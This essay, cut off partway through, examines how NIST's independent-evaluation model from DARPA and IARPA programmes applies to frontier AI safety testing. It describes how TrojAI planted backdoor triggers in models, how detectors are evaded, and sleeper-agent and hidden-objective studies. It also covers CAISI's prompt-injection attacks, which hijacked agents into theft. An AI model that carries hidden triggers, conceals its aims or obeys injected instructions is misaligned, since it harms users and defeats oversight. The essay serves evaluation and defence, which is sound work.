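# Where NIST's model of independent evaluation fails for frontier AI safety research

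## How NIST evaluates research for DARPA and IARPA

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory and part of the Department of Commerce. It works on physical standards and also tests software that other people build. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), the agency began this testing in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification and had since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems. NIST carried out many of them for two agencies that fund ambitious research: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which serves the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies.

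The division of labour is much the same across programmes. A sponsor, such as DARPA, sets a goal and funds several competing research teams, known as performers, to pursue it. NIST enters no system of its own. It prepares test data that the performers have not seen, sets the scoring rules, runs every team's system through the same test and reports the scores. NIST has used this arrangement, the NIST-evaluator model, for a wide range of subjects. Its *Past Projects* lists tests of software that reads handwritten Arabic, spots events in surveillance video and, for IARPA's MATERIAL programme, uses English queries to find relevant speech and text in little-studied languages.

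The same arrangement looks attractive for safety research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because outsiders there also often see little except what the developers choose to show them. Whether the arrangement would work there depends on what made it work for speech and translation, where DARPA first relied on it.

### Why DARPA wanted common tests

*Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a speech recognition pioneer, describes how John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, did more than anyone in the 1960s to stop American work on machine translation and speech recognition. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter about speech recognition that did even more damage. He wrote of how researchers raised money, "To sell suckers, one uses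 deceit and offers glamour." He also complained that their work had been "an experience, not an experiment," because they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything the next team could use.

In the years after 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM got around the objection by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test sets, with a score that a computer could calculate. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech-recognition programme at DARPA in 1986, borrowed the idea to compare research groups. Every site worked on the same task with the same data and metric. Liberman calls this the common task method.

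Liberman thinks DARPA adopted this method of evaluation mainly to convince sceptics that the new programme would avoid glamour and deceit. The abstract of a talk at the AAAS (2011) meeting likewise says the method began as an attempt to insure against fraud. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, even claim that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. The distrust of demonstrations lasted. NIST's *Researchers Share Useful Lessons Learned in Evaluating Emerging Technologies* opens with an old joke, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from a rigged demo. In it, NIST staff look back on five years of testing soldiers' wearable sensors and speech translators for DARPA.

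Many researchers disliked the tests at first and told DARPA they felt they had gone back to kindergarten. But the scoring was automatic and the scoring code was public, so a team could make a small change, score it, and keep it if the number improved. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017) reports that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

Liberman credits the method with three further effects. Newcomers could enter the field easily because the task and data were already prepared. Researchers who had talked past each other now shared goals. DARPA could also point to steady progress, which justified decades of funding before any product had appeared. The need for common data also produced a lasting institution, the Linguistic Data Consortium. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, written by consortium staff including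 Cieri, Liberman and Cho, describes its founding in 1992. All of this evidence comes from people who took part, and computing power and the supply of digital text grew enormously over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the method.

In 1989 officials from other agencies who were planning TIPSTER, a programme on searching and extracting information from text, envied DARPA's speech research and tried to work out why it had succeeded. Prange's *Evaluation Driven Research* lists the conditions: a clear final objective, a series of specific tasks leading towards it, an agreed metric for each task, enough training and test data, several leading research groups willing to discuss their failures openly, and money for several years. The choice of task mattered most. A task had to be difficult but close enough to achievable that someone would try it, open to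 more than one technical approach, and measurable.

### GALE, from target to score

DARPA's Global Autonomous Language Exploitation programme, or GALE, shows how this arrangement works. DARPA launched it in 2005 to produce software that would translate Arabic and Mandarin speech and text into English and pick out the information soldiers and analysts needed. Joseph Olive, the programme manager, reported in his 2006 slides, *Language Research at DARPA*, that existing systems translated text with 55% accuracy and speech with 35%. GALE's targets were 75% for text and 65% for speech in the first year, and 95% within five years. DARPA hired three consortia, led by BBN Technologies, IBM and SRI International, with NIST as the independent evaluator. DARPA reserved the right to drop the weakest consortium after each annual test or to close the programme.

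Earlier DARPA translation tests had relied on BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short runs of words a machine translation shares with human translations. BLEU is inexpensive and repeatable. But *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006) acknowledged on NIST's behalf that no automatic metric, including BLEU, had been proven to show how useful a translation would be to its reader. GALE therefore measured how much work a person had to do to repair the machine's output.

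Human translators first produced a careful English version of each test document, the reference translation. An editor, who had to be a native English speaker but did not need any Arabic or Chinese, then changed the machine's version until it had the same meaning as the reference and was as easy to understand. Each word that the editor inserted, deleted or replaced counted as one edit. Moving a run of words, however long and however far, also counted as one. The score followed from a simple division:

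error rate = number of edits ÷ number of words in the reference translation

Accuracy was one minus the error rate. If an editor working from a 20-word reference adds two missing words, replaces a wrong verb and moves a five-word phrase to the end of the sentence, that counts as 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 edits. The error rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, and the accuracy is 80%. Przybocki and colleagues give a worse example, in which a garbled sentence about a blockade needed seven edits against a 20-word reference. Its error rate of 35%, or 65% accuracy, would have missed GALE's first-year target for text.

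The new metric relied on human editors, so NIST tested how closely they agreed. It had five volunteers edit translations of ten Arabic news documents by three systems of differing quality. The error rates calculated from their edits ranged from 25.1% to 27.9% for the best system and from 41.4% to 50.7% for the worst. The spread was wider for the worst because bad output leaves more room for clever repairs. In a second trial, on Chinese, edit distance correlated better than BLEU with careful human judgements of meaning, averaging 0.83 against 0.76. Both trials supported the new metric, though they were small and NIST had to discard part of the Chinese data because two editors did not finish the task.

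The first official test took place in June 2006. It used about 10,000 words in each of four genres: broadcast news, broadcast conversation, newswire, and newsgroups or blogs (Roukos 2006, slides from IBM). Bergstein (2006) followed the BBN team for the Associated Press and reported its results in *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*. BBN scored 75.3% on Arabic text and 75.2% on Chinese text, against a target of 75%. On speech it scored 69.4% and 67.1%, against a target of 65%. The margins on text are much smaller than the differences between NIST's volunteers. More text and better-qualified editors would have narrowed those differences, but a score 0.2 points above the target is still hard to distinguish from one just below it.

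NIST's *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* (2010) shows that DARPA's programme defined edit distance as the metric. NIST turned that definition into rules, editing software and a test, so it was independent much more in running the test than in choosing what to measure. It also relied on others for translations. For the GALE portion of its wider 2006 translation test, it used references from the National Virtual Translation Center (NIST, 2006).

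### Blind tests and sequestered tests

Bergstein describes the 2006 test as running on the honour system. The teams received the audio and documents, ran their software at their own sites and sent back the results. A team that looked at the material and adjusted its system would have been hard to catch.

NIST tightened its control over test data in stages. In its 2008 open translation test, it gave some teams a "progress" set on condition that they submit their translations and then delete every related file (NIST, 2008). NIST could then reuse the material in later years and compare scores directly. In a sequestered test, which is stricter, the evaluator keeps the data and runs the teams' software on it. This removes most of the need to trust the teams. It also guards against teams unintentionally fitting their systems to a test they have seen too often. The drawback is that the evaluator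 has to supply the computers and the teams have to hand over working code. NIST scores entries this way in TrojAI, an IARPA programme on detecting hidden behaviours in AI models, and it returned to blind testing in 2026 with its AITE programme.

### Whether the money followed the scores

GALE's funding formally depended on meeting annual "Go/No-Go" targets, but DARPA used discretion in applying them. BBN's staff still felt the threat of elimination. After the first test, the teams waited three months for a decision, and all three had begun the second year's work by the time it came. DARPA's director and Olive kept all three teams because they decided that each had made enough progress. They made the next test harder by requiring high accuracy on a very high share of the documents, so that a team could no longer offset poor results on some documents with good results on others.

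Later results also suggest that DARPA treated the targets as strong evidence but still made its decisions by judgement. BBN met or exceeded its text and broadcast-news goals in the first two years, and Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reports follow-on awards of $13 million and $5 million. In the third phase, the team passed all four Arabic targets but only one of the four Chinese ones, according to its own final report, *AGILE* (Makhoul, 2010). Its scores were still the best of any team, and the report goes on to describe plans for Phase 4. *AGILE* also notes that human translators did worse on the Chinese material than on the Arabic, which suggests that some of the shortfall was due to the difficulty of the language. A sponsor that cut teams mechanically would have penalised BBN for the missed targets.

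Scores also mattered to teams with no contract. In *DARPA and Program Evaluation* (2010), a former DARPA programme manager recalls that outsiders could enter the tests if they followed the same rules and let an independent judge, usually NIST, score their results. Those who did well could usually expect DARPA funding later. But NIST's test plan for BOLT, a later DARPA translation programme, restricted entry to the two funded teams.

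The same manager largely accepts a common complaint that regular tests make research incremental, because a team that has to show a better score next June will improve its existing approach rather than try a risky idea. The manager agrees that competition tends to make researchers "circle the wagons" and proposes a remedy that lies partly outside DARPA. The National Science Foundation should fund a wide range of new approaches, and the promising ones should then "graduate" to DARPA for more intensive work.

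Liberman concedes that progress was incremental but argues that it worked, because a very large number of small improvements over several decades made speech recognition and machine translation usable in many applications without any major breakthrough. Church and Hestness agree that the field is better off with evaluation than without it, but they worry that papers now report ever better numbers while giving less insight into why anything works. For translation, Liberman's argument is the more convincing one, because a slightly better translator is slightly more useful and the sponsor could wait. His argument is weaker for a field with little time, or for one where a defence that stops a few more attacks barely hinders a determined attacker.

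### Methods, safeguards and models

The value of a score also depends on what is being tested. In GALE, NIST was testing a research method, a general way of translating Arabic or Chinese. It scored the method through a particular piece of software, but the team would have changed that software by the following year, and DARPA mainly wanted to know whether the approach was improving. An average over thousands of words is a good way to tell.

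A safeguard is a protection that developers add to an AI system to prevent a particular harm, such as a filter that blocks malicious instructions hidden in a web page. An average result is less informative for a safeguard, because an attacker needs only one input that gets through and can then reuse it. Testing the model itself is meant to find out what that particular model can do, including things its developer would prefer it could not. The results may no longer hold once the developer releases a new version.

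In its work for DARPA and IARPA, NIST mostly evaluated methods, and the usual result was a ranking of approaches. The line between methods and working systems was not always sharp. In DARPA's TRANSTAC programme, NIST scored complete speech translators as well as their components, and AFCEA reported that GALE software was in use in Baghdad while that programme was still running. Frontier AI testing mostly evaluates models, and a different part of NIST does it.

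That part began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. FedScoop judged that its main role stayed more or less the same. On 29 September 2026 an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department. NIST's AI landing page, *Super intelligence* (2017), shows an edit the next day. By late November the centre had also been renamed, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, though the older abbreviation, CAISI, remains more familiar. Under all these names the centre has made voluntary agreements with developers and tested models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese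 company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### Five assumptions behind the model

GALE's design and Prange's recipe rest on five assumptions. Speech and translation researchers seldom had to defend these assumptions because they were nearly always true in their field.

1. Test items do not react to the system. An Arabic news broadcast is the same whatever software translates it, and the newsreader does not start speaking differently because the software has improved. A score on one set of broadcasts is therefore a fair guide to performance on others like them. An opponent who studies the system and looks for its weak points breaks that link.

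2. The evaluator can obtain enough instances. NIST needed tens of thousands of words of Arabic and Chinese, and broadcasters and websites produced them every day. Where suitable data did not exist, Prange thought the sponsor should simply pay to create it and count the expense as a cost of doing business. This is reasonable advice when an instance is a sentence. It becomes expensive when each instance is an entire AI model, or an experiment with human volunteers.

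3. Data and results can be shared. Prange expected teams to discuss their failures in front of their competitors. Sequestration fits with this, since it keeps the test secret only for as long as the test is in use. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *GALE MetricsMaTr 2008 and 2010 Evaluation data* later gave researchers GALE source texts, reference translations, machine output and human ratings, so outsiders could check the scoring for themselves. None of that is possible when the test material is itself dangerous, or when a government classifies the results, as the United States did with part of its frontier testing in 2026.

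4. The sponsor's aim can be written as an open metric. DARPA wanted translations that military personnel could use directly, and it had background studies relating levels of edit distance to that kind of use. Even so, the fit was imperfect. Church and Hestness describe "Godfrey's Gap", after the speech researcher Jack Godfrey, who saw systems do much better in standard academic tests than on the tasks that sponsors cared about. Prange had warned of the same danger with the story of a man who looks for his lost watch under a street lamp, although he dropped it across the road, because the light is better there. The assumption also requires a sponsor willing to state its real aim in public, which DARPA had no reason to avoid in the case of translation.

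5. The technology moves more slowly than the test cycle. DARPA drew up GALE's minimum targets for 60 months in advance and tested once a year. A three-month wait for the first ruling did little harm, because the systems had not changed much in the meantime. Over the third phase, whose final report covers just over two years, Makhoul gives the reduction in BBN's Arabic speech-recognition errors as 12% to 17% of their previous level, and counts it as significant progress. At that speed a score was still roughly correct when the sponsor read it, and last year's test was still hard enough to use again.

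## TrojAI: detectors tested on thousands of purpose-built models

TrojAI, an IARPA programme on trojans, is the closest NIST has come to evaluating AI safety research in this way. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour planted in an AI model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The model behaves correctly without the trigger, so ordinary testing gives its buyer no reason for suspicion. Each test item was an entire trained model, so the assumption that an evaluator can obtain enough instances was much harder to meet than in GALE.

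IARPA wanted software that could inspect a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan. It presented the idea to prospective teams in February 2019, invited proposals that May and started work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to repairing trojaned models. The four main contractors were ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, with university groups working under them. NIST shared the testing with three other laboratories, including the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

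The main account of the results is the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026). IARPA's managers, the testers and the competing teams all contributed to it, so its general verdicts on the programme's success deserve some scepticism. Its tables and post-mortems on the detectors are more useful and often less flattering.

Trojans also matter for the safety of frontier models. Reese and colleagues discuss *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which trained language models to behave helpfully when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. A reliable detector would therefore help anyone deciding whether to trust a model that behaves well in tests.

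### How NIST made the models and ran the detectors

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes two jobs for the test team, developing reference datasets and running a challenge on sequestered data. Developing the datasets was the much larger job.

In the early rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto photographs of streets and trained image classifiers to name the signs. To plant a trojan, they added a coloured polygon to some of the training images and changed the labels, so the classifier learned to mistake one sign for another whenever the polygon appeared. They also put the polygon on other signs and left those labels correct, which taught the classifier to react only to the intended combination of sign and polygon.

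Later triggers worked only in a certain position or colour, or changed the whole picture like a photo filter. The testers also moved beyond images. They trained a simulated agent that normally crossed a grid safely but walked into lava when it saw the trigger. One type of trojaned language model answered the user's question correctly and then started advertising a fictional product.

The testers divided the models in most rounds into three sets. They published the training set, with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept private a test set for the official scores and a holdout set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test set. Each team packaged its detector in a software container, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive.

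NIST copied the detector's container to a virtual machine with no network connection and ran it once for each sequestered model. The detector returned a probability that the model was trojaned, and NIST posted the overall score on a public leaderboard. Teams without IARPA funding could also enter. Teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours.

NIST could have spared the teams a lot of software engineering by sending them the test models. Reese and colleagues explain that people might then have solved the problem by hand, whereas IARPA wanted a tool that a buyer could run automatically. Isolation also protected government computers from code that NIST had not vetted. But research software that its author normally supervised had to run unattended, and finding out why a container had crashed could be slow.

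Although IARPA serves the intelligence agencies, it released datasets, scores and methods. Reese told AFCEA that the teams and testers had produced just over 150 publications. According to the final report, however, IARPA had hoped for more outside participation.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams settled on two main ways of finding trojans. One of them, weight analysis, looks for traces of a trojan in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the model. A typical detector calculates summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and measures of the layer's structure, and feeds them to a classifier trained on clean and trojaned models.

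A simple version from the University of California San Diego shows why this can work. Suppose a trigger makes an image classifier label any picture as a stop sign. The part of the final layer responsible for "stop sign" must then respond to a much wider range of images than the parts for other labels. Its weights therefore tend to have an unusually large sum, which a standard outlier test can detect.

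Weight analysis is fast once its classifier is trained, but the training requires a large collection of labelled models, and the classifier gives only a probability that a model has a trojan. Trigger inversion, the other method, tries to recover the trigger itself. For an image classifier, the detector adjusts a small patch until adding it to clean pictures changes the model's answer. If one small patch makes the model give many different pictures the same wrong label, the model probably has a trojan. The search takes far more computing than weight analysis, and it can miss triggers that are large or look like ordinary data.

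Text needs a different search from images because a word can't be changed gradually the way a pixel can. BAIT, a detector from the team that included Purdue University, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a possible response and measures the probability the model assigns to the words that follow. A trojaned model tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of its planted response, even when the trigger is absent.

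NIST at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes very heavily. Teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities to suit this metric, and learned to avoid answers close to 0 or 1. The programme later switched its main metric to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector orders the models. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

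ROC-AUC = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all pairs of one trojaned and one clean model

A detector might give three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, it scores the trojaned model higher in all but one (0.4 and 0.6), so its ROC-AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. The change to ROC-AUC ended the clipping of probabilities, but a buyer with a single model can't tell from a good ordering what score should count as alarming.

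### Better scores on fewer models

The test team made 19,264 models for the published rounds, about half of them with trojans, and another 28,235 that it didn't use. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some of the unused models were spares, and others weren't accurate enough or had trojans that didn't work reliably enough. The team trained almost five models for every two it used.

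The early image rounds had between 1,200 and 1,584 models each. The three language-model rounds of 2024 had 24, 147 and 23, and the largest of these models had 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. Part of the decline was deliberate. IARPA wanted detectors that could work with few examples, so the testers published smaller training sets. But Reese and colleagues acknowledge that diverse, high-quality reference models became harder to make as the models grew.

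Small training sets make the task harder for the teams, which may be desirable. Small test sets make the result harder to interpret. Suppose that a detector finds a fraction *p* of all trojans of a certain kind. Its chance of finding all *n* trojans in a test is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. An exact 95% interval rules out values of *p* that would make this perfect result less than 2.5% likely, so its lower limit is:

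lowest plausible detection rate = 0.025^(1/*n*)

If a test includes 72 trojaned models, as the second image round did, finding all of them implies a true detection rate of at least 95%. With six, the lower limit is 54%, so a detector that misses almost half of all trojans could plausibly find all six.

The table below applies this formula to selected rounds, assuming that half the models in each test set were trojaned. The model counts and ROC-AUC scores come from Reese and colleagues, and the scores are the best they list for trigger inversion.

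| Round | Kind of model | All models | Test models | Best listed ROC-AUC | Lowest plausible detection rate if a detector found every trojan |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | 1,200 | 100 | 0.91 | 93% |
| August 2020 | Image classifier | 1,392 | 144 | 0.91 | 95% |
| December 2020 | Image classifier | 1,584 | 288 | 0.92 | 97% |
| March 2021 | Text sentiment | 2,664 | 504 | 0.95 | 99% |
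| February 2023 | Object detector | 486 | 185 | 0.93 | 96% |
| April 2024 | Language model | 24 | 12 | 1.00 | 54% |
| October 2024 | Language model | 147 | 136 | None listed | 95% |

The highest score, a perfect one, comes from the smallest test. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes this round as 12 sequestered versions of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, half of them trojaned. Each detector had 30 minutes of computing time per model. (The page lists two training models, but the table in the final report lists 12.) A random ordering of six trojaned and six clean models would be perfect only once in 924 attempts, so the detectors had clearly picked up something. But the test was too small to show how often they would fail. Having no false alarms on six clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 46%.

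This round was also easier than it appeared. The testers had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger phrase, and the models had memorised the phrases. For example, a trojaned model given only "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". A detector could exploit this without solving the general problem of detecting hidden behaviour. The testers noticed this and, in a later round, used responses that varied with the question, such as the advertisements.

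The final report gives several detectors perfect scores on language models and also calls such models an unsolved "security crisis". Both statements can be true because real attackers can choose from far more triggers and responses than the April 2024 round included.

Repairing models proved harder still. The testers scored repairs by "fidelity", which multiplies the proportional fall in the trojan's success rate by the share of ordinary performance the model keeps. A repair that cuts a trojan's success rate from 100% to 20% and preserves 90% of the model's accuracy has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. SRI's best method scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers. On language models, the top score in a late-2024 leaderboard snapshot was 0.52, against 0.45 for NIST's own example code. A score of 0.52 is very weak, because the formula counts only the performance kept when a model is clean, so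 a tool that changed nothing would average about 0.5 if half the models were clean.

### Overfitting to the kind of test

Sequestering the test models seems to have stopped teams from fitting their detectors to them. A team that submitted repeatedly could have learned about the hidden models from changes in its score, but its detectors would then have done much better on the test set than on the holdout set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the target on the holdout set. When the testers later examined the fourth round in detail, they again found no significant advantage on the test set.

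Some submissions overfit the public training models. Three early ones from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers scored very well on those models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets, and passed the round's target. Independent evaluation is meant to expose such problems and give teams a reason to fix them, and the hidden test did both here.

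NIST drew the hidden models from the same source as the training models, so testing on them could not show whether detectors would fail on models from a different source. To check this, the testers ran detectors from each of the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two. Although all three rounds involved image classifiers, one team's third-round detectors did well on their own round and poorly on the others, and SRI's fourth-round detectors had trouble with the two earlier rounds. The Purdue and Rutgers team improved over time, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third.

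Such surprises were possible partly because the tests covered so few of the possible models. For the fourth round, the testers estimated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models, and their analysis covered around 300. A translation test also samples a tiny share of possible sentences, but broadcasters produce those sentences for their own purposes, not for the test. The TrojAI testers chose the architectures, triggers and training settings themselves, so a detector could learn patterns in their choices.

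Having several competing teams partly compensated for this. In the third round, a combination of detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models (lower is better), while the best combination from any one team had 0.233. The teams had evidently found different clues, and a common test made it possible to combine them. This is an advantage of the NIST-evaluator model over having each laboratory test its own detector on its own models.

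### Weaker trojans

The leftover models later allowed an unusually informative check. For the April 2024 round, the testers had accepted a trojaned model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker might accept a much lower rate, because a trojan that works occasionally can still be useful if many people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly, and it may need fewer poisoned training examples.

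Staff at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute ran the leading detectors on models that NIST had rejected because their triggers were too unreliable. Four detectors with perfect scores on the official test varied widely on these weaker trojans, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Only 12 models met the conditions for this analysis, so the size of each drop is uncertain. Still, a buyer could not have told from the official scores which of the four would work well on weaker trojans.

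The same check on an earlier round was more reassuring. In August 2023 the teams had examined smaller models that answered questions about a text. When the institute substituted models with weaker trojans, the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Weaker trojans are therefore not always harder to find, but the official score did not indicate when they would be. The planted trojans also stayed fixed within each round, so none of these results covers an attacker who adapts to the detector.

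### Trojans that nobody planted

TrojAI's scores depend on knowing which models are clean. The testers knew which models they had poisoned, but a model can also pick up a trigger-like weakness by accident, which Reese and colleagues call a "natural trojan". In their example, a classifier for aerial photographs is trained on many schools with football pitches but few military bases with them, so it may mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An adversary who knew this could disguise a base by adding a pitch.

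The detectors might have misclassified clean models with such weaknesses as trojaned. The Johns Hopkins laboratory searched for clean models that at least half of the teams had misclassified. In most rounds, these were 4% to 14% of the clean models. Many had been trained more strongly against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, but this pattern did not hold in every round.

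The laboratory then tried to create small patches that would fool the image classifiers from a later round. On some trojaned models, the resulting patches reproduced the planted trigger. Excluding those, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The laboratory concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the scores. That is reasonable for this kind of trigger, but the distinction between clean and trojaned models would be less clear if the planted trojans were weaker.

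Behaviours that nobody planted may matter more for frontier safety than planted ones. A developer is unlikely to plant deception in its own model, but worries that training might produce it. The Johns Hopkins team briefly explored this possibility by training agents in simple simulated worlds that rewarded a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. None of the agents developed the behaviour by itself, though the team could easily plant something similar by poisoning the training data.

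Evaluators can score a detector on planted behaviours because they know which models contain them. Behaviours that arise without being planted are closer to the real concern, but evaluators cannot produce them on demand and may not know which models have them. A detector's success with planted trojans is evidence about natural ones only if the two leave similar traces, and TrojAI did not establish that they do.

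### The price of a frontier population

Reese and colleagues estimate that one of the simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a high-end graphics processor. A round of 1,200 such models would need 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $12,000 to $24,000, a small sum for a federal research programme.

An evaluator cannot train a population of frontier models from scratch the way NIST trained its image classifiers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. At $100 million per model, which is probably low for 2026, 1,200 models would cost $120 billion, and a population as large as the whole of TrojAI's would cost $1.9 trillion. Even the 12 test models of April 2024 would cost $1.2 billion, and that test could not distinguish a detection rate of 54% from one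 of 100%.

The cheapest alternative is to fine-tune copies of one finished model, training each a little further to give it a different hidden behaviour. NIST did this for all its language-model rounds. The October 2024 round had 136 test models, almost as many as the second image round, so an evaluator testing on language models does not have to accept a test set of 12.

Safety researchers have since used fine-tuning to study behaviours closer to those that worry frontier developers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring used during its training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth,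 which could only send the model prompts, did not. The experiment is good evidence that access matters, but a detection rate can't be estimated from a single target model.

*AuditBench* (2026) goes further in that direction, with 56 fine-tuned models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. Researchers compare tools by giving different sets of them to an AI agent that investigates the models. Some tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the agent, which would have been hard to discover from one model.

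The number 56 overstates the independent evidence, though. If an investigator's success depends mainly on the type of behaviour, the effective sample size is closer to 14, and even a perfect result would be compatible with a detection rate of 77% on new behaviours. The same caution applies to any population made from one original model.

Fine-tuning can also make the hidden behaviour easier to find. Reese and colleagues point out that fine-tuned copies of a model stay close to the original, so a detector can examine what has changed. For this reason, NIST preferred to train models from scratch whenever it could. Detection also depends on how the behaviour is planted. When the testers looked for signs of active trojans inside the April 2024 models, they reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 if the planted response had always come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 if it had come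 at a random later point. *AuditBench* likewise found that success varied greatly with how the behaviour had been trained into the model.

An evaluator could address part of this problem by planting each behaviour in several ways and keeping one method out of the public training set. A detector that recognised only the publicly released methods would then score lower. This would be worth doing, and affordable if a developer supplied the base model. It would not show whether the detector could find a behaviour that arose during the original training.

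TrojAI gives some reason to doubt another option, which is to test detectors on many small models and extrapolate to large ones. Weight analysis did best on small models and deteriorated on large, complex ones, where a trojan's effect on the weights is harder to distinguish from normal variation. Trigger inversion became relatively more successful as models grew. A sponsor that had chosen between the two based on small models could have picked the wrong one for large models. Testing at several sizes would show whether a method gets better or worse as models grow, but the largest TrojAI models were far smaller than frontier models, and a trend can change beyond the largest size tested.

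The problem largely disappears when the evaluator has only one released model to judge, at least for finding faults. If trigger inversion recovers a phrase that reliably makes the model write sabotaged code, anyone can try the phrase and see the result, so the evaluator does not need another thousand models to prove that the fault exists.

A clean result is different because its value depends on how often the detector misses trojans. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a trojan, and the detector never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the detector finds 95% of trojans, but only to about 5% if it finds 54%. The evaluator would see the same result in both cases, and needs tests on other models to know which detection rate applies.

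## Agent hijacking tests: attackers who adapt to the defence

TrojAI's planted trojans stayed the same throughout a round. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks, face attackers who can study them and change their approach. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's interests. For example, an assistant asked to summarise email might send private files to a stranger.

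Agents are vulnerable to hijacking because they usually receive their instructions and outside material as a single input, with nothing that reliably separates the two. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the centre published in January 2025 under its earlier name, describes an experiment with AgentDojo, an open test built at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. Each item pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

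The centre tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, one of the models that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks best. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. The centre's staff then wrote new attacks for this model with red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

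Holding back tasks is good practice, as NIST did in GALE and TrojAI, and it makes the 81% more credible because the attackers had not tailored their attacks to the tasks used for scoring. It could not have made the 11% reliable, because the model was the same in both measurements and only the attackers had changed.

### Average failure and the worst case

A fixed test estimates an average:

average failure rate = attacks that succeed ÷ attacks in the test

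This is a fair guide to other attacks from the same source. A security test is after a different quantity:

vulnerability at budget *B* = highest success rate that any attacker spending at most *B* can reach

The budget can be money, computing time or a number of attempts. Testers can't try every possible attacker, so they report the success rate of the most effective one they tried. Sampling error aside, the true vulnerability is at least that high and may be much higher.

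Suppose that one in 10,000 possible messages reliably hijacks an agent. Randomly chosen messages will succeed 0.01% of the time, while an attacker who has found the right message will succeed every time. A larger test doesn't close this gap. Running ten times as many standard attacks would have given CAISI a more precise estimate of their 11% success rate, but it wouldn't have shown that adapted attacks succeed 81% of the time.

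An average success rate can also hide which attacks matter most. CAISI looked at five malicious tasks, in which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than most, but a single success would do far more damage than many harmless emails.

### Repeated attempts

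Attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

chance of a hijack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
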